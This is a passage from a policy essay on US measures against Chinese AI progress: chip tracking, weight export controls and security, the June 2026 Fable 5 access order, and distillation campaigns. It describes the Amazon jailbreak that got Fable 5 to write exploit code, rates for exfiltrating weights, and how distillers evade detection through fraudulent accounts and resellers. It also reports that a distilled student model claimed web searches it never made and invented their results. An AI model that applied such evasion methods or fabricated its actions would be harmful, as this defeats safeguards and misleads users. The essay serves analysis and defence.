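A smuggler with physical access to a chip can spend months trying to break its security, and laboratory researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from processors designed to protect them.

Nvidia's earlier attempt to restrict how its chips are used is a discouraging precedent. In 2021, the company tried to keep cryptocurrency miners from buying up its gaming cards by making the cards detect mining and halve their mining speed. Within weeks, it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one card. By the following year, miners had a program that restored full speed on the later cards. AI chips could have stronger protection, but their buyers would also have more money to spend on breaking it, and perhaps a government's help.

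The strength of a chip's protection depends heavily on whether one successful attack works on every chip. An attack on a flaw in shared software does, and anyone can copy the method at almost no cost. If each chip has its own key deep in the silicon, an attacker may have to open every chip separately and will ruin some of them. Epoch reports that smuggled servers can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. On a $30,000 chip, this is a premium of $15,000 to $30,000. Even imperfect protection therefore hurts smugglers, as long as defeating it costs more per chip than this premium.

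New hardware would also take years to make a difference. It would not affect the chips already in use, and smugglers have no reason to install a firmware update that reports their chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original bill would have required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them.

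The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is looser. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism" covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" are enough to qualify (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Commerce Department chooses the method, so it could decide not to require electronic tracking. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options also include company attestations and, as the strictest, a signal that a chip sends when it comes online.

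Audits work on any chip and need no new technology. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits may be announced in advance, and an owner who knows the date can bring chips back for the day or hide evidence. An inspector also has to check that the machines are real and that their serial numbers match. Epoch lists one case in which a broker's order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia had to inspect the site. The inspection was mainly to see that the equipment was properly installed, and Epoch still counts the chips as smuggled.

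The committee also lengthened the deadlines. Commerce would have a year to require a basic mechanism, compared with 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years, up from one, to assess stronger mechanisms. It could then require them within another two years, but would not have to. If the act became law in December 2026 on these terms, basic checks might not be compulsory until December 2027 and stronger ones until December 2030. Within the first year, Commerce would also have to make companies report any signs of tampering and any chips whose location they can't confirm.

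According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an earlier draft did not require a kill switch, and it banned features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft left more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

The House defence bill now includes the Chip Security Act, along with the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The text was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Negotiators may have changed the act's terms since March.

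### Is tracking infeasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when technical safeguards came up. "They never put anything in writing," he told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 12 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about his account.

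Foster sponsors the bill, and his account of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. But Nvidia has also called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill and says that prototypes already run on H100s. This can be consistent with the "low" rating that Barnett and colleagues gave to location tracking, because they were assessing secure functions in hardware, and a software prototype can work and still be easy to disable.

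Nvidia's recent actions make the industry's claim harder to defend. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool against smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). These companies will have to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*).

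That requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, but might not cover a front company posing as an ordinary business. It also depends on Nvidia to punish its own customers. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed the tool to detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

The trade associations have a better argument for wanting companies to validate tracking "at a global deployment scale" before the law requires it. If BIS checked a million chips every day and 0.1% failed for innocent reasons, it would receive 1,000 false alarms a day, far more than it has staff to investigate. This is a good reason to allow repeated checks and time for repairs before anyone reports a chip, but a weaker reason to delay the whole system, because nobody can test tracking on a global scale without deploying it widely.

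In 2025 Foster proposed preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, verified before the chip could connect. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes his original plan as cryptographic challenges that use technology already in the chips. A location check needs little more than that, but preventing chips from starting without permission is much riskier, because a fault or a stolen signing key could shut down honest customers' chips.

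### The fear of back doors

A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to enter or control a device. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip, citing calls in Washington for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later, its chief security officer wrote that the chips had no kill switches either and should never have them, because hackers and hostile governments would try to use them.

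The history of the Clipper chip supports this argument. In 1993 the US government promoted the chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials obtain the keys. The next year the researcher Matt Blaze showed how users could bypass the part that gave officials access, and the project soon failed.

A location check is much less intrusive than the Clipper chip. A server sends the AI chip a random number and the chip replies. This need not give the server access to the customer's data or the ability to stop the chip. The designers could publish how the check works so that customers could test it. But the check would require an outside connection, even for customers who want to keep a data centre entirely offline.

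Publishing the design would probably not satisfy Beijing. A buyer can't inspect tens of billions of transistors to confirm that a chip contains only what its maker describes, and a later update could change the firmware. China also had a commercial reason to make the accusation, because it wanted its companies to buy from Huawei.

A Chinese refusal to buy tracked chips would do little harm to an American policy meant to delay China. It would be a bigger problem if the United States wanted to sell chips under conditions, because that policy needs both customers and a way to check on them, and stronger checks may mean fewer customers.

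## Can model weights and access to models be withheld?

A trained model is a file of weights. A thief can copy it without removing the original, so the owner may never find out, whereas an inspector can notice when a chip is missing. The thief can then make more copies at almost no expense, and no government can recover them all.

In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them for anyone to download, and Meta's requests to take copies down did not stop them from spreading. A leak like this is permanent, but the leaked model loses value as its developer trains better ones.

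### How large is the file?

The size of a model's file is roughly

number of weights × bytes per weight.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Rounding each weight to one byte usually reduces quality only slightly and halves the file to 405 gigabytes. The leading American developers don't publish the size of their models, but one with 2 trillion weights would take up 4 terabytes at two bytes each and fit on a portable drive.

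A connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry those 4 terabytes out of a data centre in under an hour. A thief who wanted to avoid attention could send 1 megabyte a second and finish in 46 days.

A rival that stole a model's weights would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train. Meta's training run used about 31 million chip-hours, while a version of the model that stores each weight in one byte fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100s. The rival would therefore skip the stage of development that chip controls restrict most, though it would need many more chips to serve millions of users.

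### Classification 4E091

BIS has written one export classification for model weights, 4E091, which was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

That was a lot of computing at the time. According to *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1. At the same efficiency, 10^26 operations would take about 82 million chip-hours, or almost five weeks on 100,000 H100s.

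A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS would presume approval for close allies and denial for everyone else, as National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains. The requirement was worldwide because anyone with a copy of the weights can send them anywhere, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025).

The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). The rule measured strength by training operations, so the threshold would rise automatically when someone published a stronger open-weight model. If that model had been trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the rule would no longer cover closed models trained with fewer. BIS could also raise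 the threshold by amending the rule, and Gibson Dunn expected it to.

A company might also train an open-weight model further and keep the result closed. The result was controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. In the example above, the limit would be 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

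Counting operations is simple, but the count becomes a worse guide to capability over time. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer could match a model at the threshold with a quarter of the operations 16 months later, and could export the weights without a licence. The exemption for publication also meant that a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to a data centre in India could legally post them on the internet, where anyone could download them, including people in China.

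No leading American developer was planning to sell its weights to a Chinese company, so in practice 4E091 would mostly have governed where developers kept their own copies. Companies from the United States and close allies could store weights in most other countries without a licence if the data centre met certain security standards. The rule also covered closed models that foreigners trained abroad on controlled chips. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this provision or that foreign developers would hear of it.

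The Commerce Department never enforced the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, later concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the policy of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

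BIS can still write a new control under the Export Control Reform Act. It can place items in a holding category, 0Y521, if it wants to restrict them before settling on a permanent classification. It can also tell a company by private letter that a particular export needs a licence, as it did in June 2026.

### Security against theft

An export control won't stop a foreign intelligence service, because it binds only people who obey the law or fear punishment. For closed models, the practical substitute is to make the weights hard to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the think tank RAND, sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

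| Level | Attackers it should withstand | RAND's rough picture of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
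| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The lower levels mostly require good ordinary security. From level 3 up, a developer has to keep copies of the weights in only a few places, cut the number of people who can access them and monitor its staff. RAND judged level 5 impossible at the time and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

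Developers rarely place themselves on this scale. Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025 with more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, but said the new standard was not designed to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. It repeated RAND's judgement that level 5 was not yet possible when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a RAND level, up to level 4, for each dangerous ability a model might have, but does not certify which level the company has reached. OpenAI uses its own categories. None of the three companies promises in these documents to keep out a determined intelligence service, the attacker that matters most if the purpose is to slow China.

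The Diffusion Rule would have made some of this compulsory for weights stored abroad. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), called for dedicated storage devices, background checks on staff and yearly certification by an outside assessor. It also required companies to limit how much data could leave through each connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough to extract the whole file within six months, it could offer only narrow functions, such as answering users' questions.

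Almost any commercial service sends out data fast enough to carry a model's weights out within six months. Extracting an 810-gigabyte weights file in that time takes about 51 kilobytes a second, which is roughly what a chatbot sends to 260 simultaneous users if each receives about 200 bytes of text a second. A limit on the rate of outgoing data can expose a crude theft, but the developer also has to check that the data is text and not pieces of the file.

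### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

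The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for exports that previously didn't require one. The Commerce Department often sends them to chip and equipment makers about particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. This letter applied to all foreigners. It covered even those in the United States because US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country.

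Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two legal grounds for the letter. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

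The law firm found the risk plausible but the legal reasoning new in several ways. For the first time, Commerce treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, which contradicted BIS's earlier advice on remote access, and it used a provision about specific countries to justify a worldwide restriction. The letter's view of access is hard to reconcile with BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026, which regulated rented compute through the supply of chips.

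The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

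Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing dangerous. In its own tests, every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong interest in the outcome of these tests. But if the results are right, the order did not keep the ability described in the Amazon report from China, because a Chinese company already had it. The government may have feared that a better jailbreak would soon expose much more, and Anthropic's tests could not rule that out. The company expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that works broadly.

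Commerce restored access in two steps. On 26 June it allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and lifted the restriction for Anthropic's foreign employees too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations.

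By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists promises to the government: early access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear how much each concession influenced Commerce's decision.

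One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal of the letter left that question unsettled. The government can also get a similar result without a letter. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in the same month at the government's request.

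The episode showed that a government can shut off a closed model within hours, which it can't do with chips already sold. But if the developer can't tell its users apart, everyone loses access. American hospitals and banks lost Fable 5, while the Chinese companies that such a control might be meant for were already barred from using it.

### Companies' bans on Chinese-owned customers

The leading American developers do not offer their models in China. OpenAI began blocking API requests from China in July 2024. Microsoft said at the time that eligible Chinese business customers could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, on servers outside China, so OpenAI's ban left at least one legal way to use its models.

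In September 2025 Anthropic went further and began refusing to serve any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it does not serve, wherever the customer operates. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese technology group therefore can't buy access. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

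Anthropic's ban resembles BIS's suspended rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, but it is much broader because the Chinese owner need not be on any list. Its ownership threshold is slightly higher. BIS's rule would cover a firm exactly half owned by a listed company, but Anthropic's percentage test requires more than half, so it would not cover a joint venture split evenly between a Chinese and an American partner.

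A developer can apply an ownership test to a large corporate customer that signs a contract and supplies company documents. It knows much less about someone who opens an account with an email address and a payment card. A user in Beijing can connect through a server in Tokyo or buy access from a reseller, and a rival can open thousands of accounts to collect answers for distillation. The bans stop Chinese companies from openly building products on American models, but they do little to stop a few engineers from trying one.

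They are also voluntary. A developer can drop its ban when it needs the revenue, and its competitors need not adopt the same one.

### Do open-weight models make all this pointless?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the United States cannot keep frontier AI from spreading by denying access to it. The day after the June order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model and advertised that anyone could run it, regardless of borders. The Chinese open-weight share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. A customer who loses access to an American model can download a Chinese open-weight model that no government can switch off.

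Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, and the order gave the company a good moment to advertise it. OpenRouter's figures leave out the many customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and they measure popularity, which depends heavily on price. A cheap model can handle most of the traffic and still be worse at the hardest tasks.

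The argument holds for any ability that a published model already has. BIS accepted this when it exempted closed models below the level of the best open one. A weight control can protect only the lead that closed models have over the best open one, for as long as that lead lasts. If the best open-weight model is six months behind the best closed one, perfect security would delay a rival's access to each new level of ability by about six months, unless the rival could build an equal model itself sooner.

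A six-month delay matters more for a model that finds software flaws than for a customer-service chatbot, because it gives defenders time to find and repair many of the flaws first. Selected organisations got Mythos 5 first for this reason. For a model like this, preventing theft also matters more than controlling access, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers and would not need a jailbreak.

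The US has so far not restricted the release of open model weights. In 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised the government to collect evidence about their risks and to change its approach if those risks passed set thresholds. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The framework does not cover open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told AI companies that month they were considering whether to include open-weight models. A review could persuade an American developer to hold back the weights of a dangerous model, but it would give Washington no say over what the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot publish.

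## Can a rival be stopped from training on a model's answers?

A developer that can't get a stronger model's weights can still train its own model on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The technique is standard, and developers often use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is over claims by American companies and the US government that Chinese developers distill American models without permission.

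### How distillation works

In its simplest form, distillation goes like this:

1. The developer collects questions, preferably ones whose answers it can check, such as maths problems or programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies, with the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. It throws away replies that are wrong or badly written.
4. It trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's weights so that each token of the teacher's reply becomes more likely.
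5. It tests the student, finds its weak spots and collects more answers on those subjects.

The teacher can also mark the student's own attempts, so that the student learns from its own mistakes. In Alibaba's 2025 report on its Qwen3 models, a student trained this way scored 74.4% on a maths contest, compared with 55.0% for one that only copied answers. This method also used about a tenth of the compute of reinforcement learning. But Alibaba owned the teacher and could read the probability it gave to every token. American companies generally don't show their customers these probabilities.

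### A small experiment in Shanghai

About two months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed that distillation can work with little data. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) selected about 5,000 o1 answers to maths problems, favouring ones in which the model reconsidered and corrected itself. They had another OpenAI model translate these into Chinese, then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. The table gives Qwen's scores out of 100.

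| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions, set 1 | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Open-ended questions, set 2 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Facts, in English | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Facts, in Chinese, set 1 | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| Facts, in Chinese, set 2 | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Resisting false claims in the question | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Safety, on the set that changed most | 92.0 | 86.5 |

The student picked up o1's way of working and applied it far beyond maths. Its answers to open-ended questions became better organised and more thorough, though three experts graded answers to only 50 questions in each set. But it sometimes claimed to have searched the web and invented the results. It didn't learn new facts, which is unsurprising because 5,000 maths answers contain few facts about anything else. To transfer broad knowledge, a developer would have to ask far more questions on far more subjects.

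The team also trained a specialised maths model on tens of thousands of distilled answers. It solved 13 of 30 problems from a hard American school contest, compared with 12 for o1-preview, which is too small a difference to mean much. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) notes that the distilled answers came from o1-mini, not o1-preview, and that o1-mini solved 21. The results table doesn't give the maths model's score before distillation, so the size of the gain is unknown.

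### Why copying answers weakens chip controls

Finding good answers takes a lot of computing power. If a developer's model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, the developer has to generate and check about 100 answers on its own chips to get one correct solution for its training data. If it instead queries a stronger American model that succeeds half the time, it needs about two attempts, and those run in an American data centre. A former Alibaba engineer described the attraction as getting repeated use out of one costly query, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

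Training on the answers takes little computing power by comparison. If the Shanghai team's 10,750 examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, one pass through them would take about 19 chip-hours at the efficiency Meta reached with Llama 3.1. A single server with eight H100s could finish in under three hours, and no chip control can prevent a training run that small.

But the student model has to be good already. According to Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen2.5-72B matched or beat the largest Llama 3.1 on every measure except following instructions. Alibaba had trained this family of models on up to 18 trillion tokens, according to *MultiMed-ST* (2025), a paper on medical translation that used a smaller Qwen model. At Meta's efficiency, training the 72-billion-weight version on that many tokens would take about 6.3 million chip-hours, some 330,000 times as many as the pass through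 the distilled examples. A developer with 760 H100s, the most that one data centre can now rent to Chinese companies without a licence, would need almost a year to do that training.

Anthropic, which supports export controls, argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. This is doubtful for collecting answers, which takes an ordinary computer and money. The argument is more convincing for the reinforcement learning that often follows, which can take a lot of compute. In this step, developers use the model being copied to write practice tasks and grade attempts at them.

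The student also needs a teacher that is ahead of it. A developer can get around this limit by combining several teachers or continuing with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers it can check, so Huang and colleagues' warning that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher is too strong. Still, a company that relies on copying gets each new skill only after somebody else has developed it, though the wait can be short. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax was collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

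### How much copying is going on?

American companies have reported fast-growing numbers of these requests. In February 2026 Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to Congress, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The same month, Anthropic said three Chinese developers made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

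By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that seven developers were involved. Alibaba alone made over 151 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 43,000 exchanges each, compared with fewer than 700 per account in the February figures.

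These counts are a poor measure of how much the developers gained. DeepSeek ran the smallest campaign, but it had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning and write out the reasoning behind finished replies, and both kinds of data are valuable even in small amounts. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens of output, they would total 151 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of what Alibaba used for the first stage of training Qwen2.5, but it would be an enormous dataset for the later stages.

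Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to the three developers with high confidence, in some cases by matching technical data in the requests to particular employees. It has not published that data, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation, because it sells the product it says they copied. Other accusers have similar interests, including OpenAI, which accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

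The US government made its own accusation on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies took billions of tokens from American models and that the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

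Parts of the advisory are careless. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have treated several campaigns as one. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, although that is an open-weight model. These mistakes don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to accept every detail on the agencies' authority.

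Some of the evidence comes from Chinese documents rather than from the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne published the findings in November 2026. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before using it to train smaller Qwen models. In another paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents. The review shows that the practice is common and fairly open. It is weaker evidence about China's best models, because many of the documented projects trained small, specialised ones.

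However, small models are enough for some military purposes. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train specialised systems that run locally, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026).

### Is it standard practice or theft?

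China's commerce ministry called the US accusations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

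The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and Anthropic agrees. The comparison with American companies is less persuasive, because leading Chinese developers publish their weights and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation. The American complaint is that Chinese developers used false accounts and broke OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service, which restrict the use of answers to build competing models.

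Distillation itself isn't illegal, and breaking a company's terms is normally a matter for contract law. Copyright offers little help, since US law protects only works with a human author. American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side said it was open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

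### How much of the gap does it explain?

The same official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside improvements in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator and favours a hard line, also calls it only part of the reason, according to Just Security.

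The argument is sharpest over Moonshot's Kimi K3, a large model released in the summer of 2026. The three US agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. But on 23 July, researchers told Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, that evidence for the claims was lacking. By then, Fable 5 had been open to the public for less than four weeks in total. Its answers could have improved K3 late in training, but they can't account for the months of work before that.

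Moonshot says its new designs and training methods made training Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as training its previous model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, though it has an obvious reason to stress its own inventions. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed but is "nothing close to the whole story", partly because K3's estimated ability roughly fits the earlier trend in Chinese models. But that trend may itself include years of distillation, so K3's fit with it can't show how much of the model's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own work.

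ByteDance might be a better comparison. In 2023, its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If ByteDance kept to the ban, the quality of its models shows roughly what a Chinese company can do without distilling American models. But ByteDance is much larger and richer than Moonshot or Z.ai, so smaller developers might depend more on distillation.

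The official claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development therefore goes further than the public evidence supports. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers much time and compute in the later stages of training, but it does not give them a base model. Better safeguards will test the claim, because Chinese progress should slow noticeably if the officials are right. One person familiar with Z.ai's work told Reuters that such safeguards were partly responsible for delaying its next model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

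### Making answers harder to collect

Identity checks are the most direct defence. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the categories that distillers exploited most. But Chinese developers often buy access from resellers instead of opening accounts themselves. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests. When Anthropic closes an account, the network soon replaces it.

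Developers therefore also look for patterns across accounts. A single request for careful data analysis is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts with shared payment details are suspicious. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than one person could produce. They also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, since a campaign spread over several of them may look harmless to each.

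Even a good detector will flag many honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 3,500 belong to a distiller, and the detector wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. If it also catches all 3,500, about 10,000 of the 13,500 flagged accounts belong to honest customers. Closing every flagged account would shut out those customers, so the company has to investigate further, which takes time and means looking more closely at what customers do.

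Another defence is to hide the model's reasoning and show only a summary, as OpenAI did with o1. This withholds the most useful material for training a rival model, but rivals can still recover some of it. The Shanghai team prompted o1-mini to expand its summaries, and DeepSeek had Claude reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to find out where an answer went wrong.

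The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that a model trained on those answers learns less. The stolen data is then less reliable, and the distiller has to spend more on checking it. This defence is also the most likely to harm a customer flagged by mistake, because a closed account is obvious but a programmer who receives slightly worse code may never learn why.

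None of these methods works well against a rival that trains on conversations somebody else collected. A company that runs a popular app on top of Claude or GPT can save its users' exchanges and sell them. The requests come from real people with ordinary questions, so there is no suspicious pattern to detect. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop but that this trade is much harder to stop. Model developers can forbid such sales in their contracts, but they would struggle to trace a file of conversations once it had been sold.

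### Blacklists and new laws

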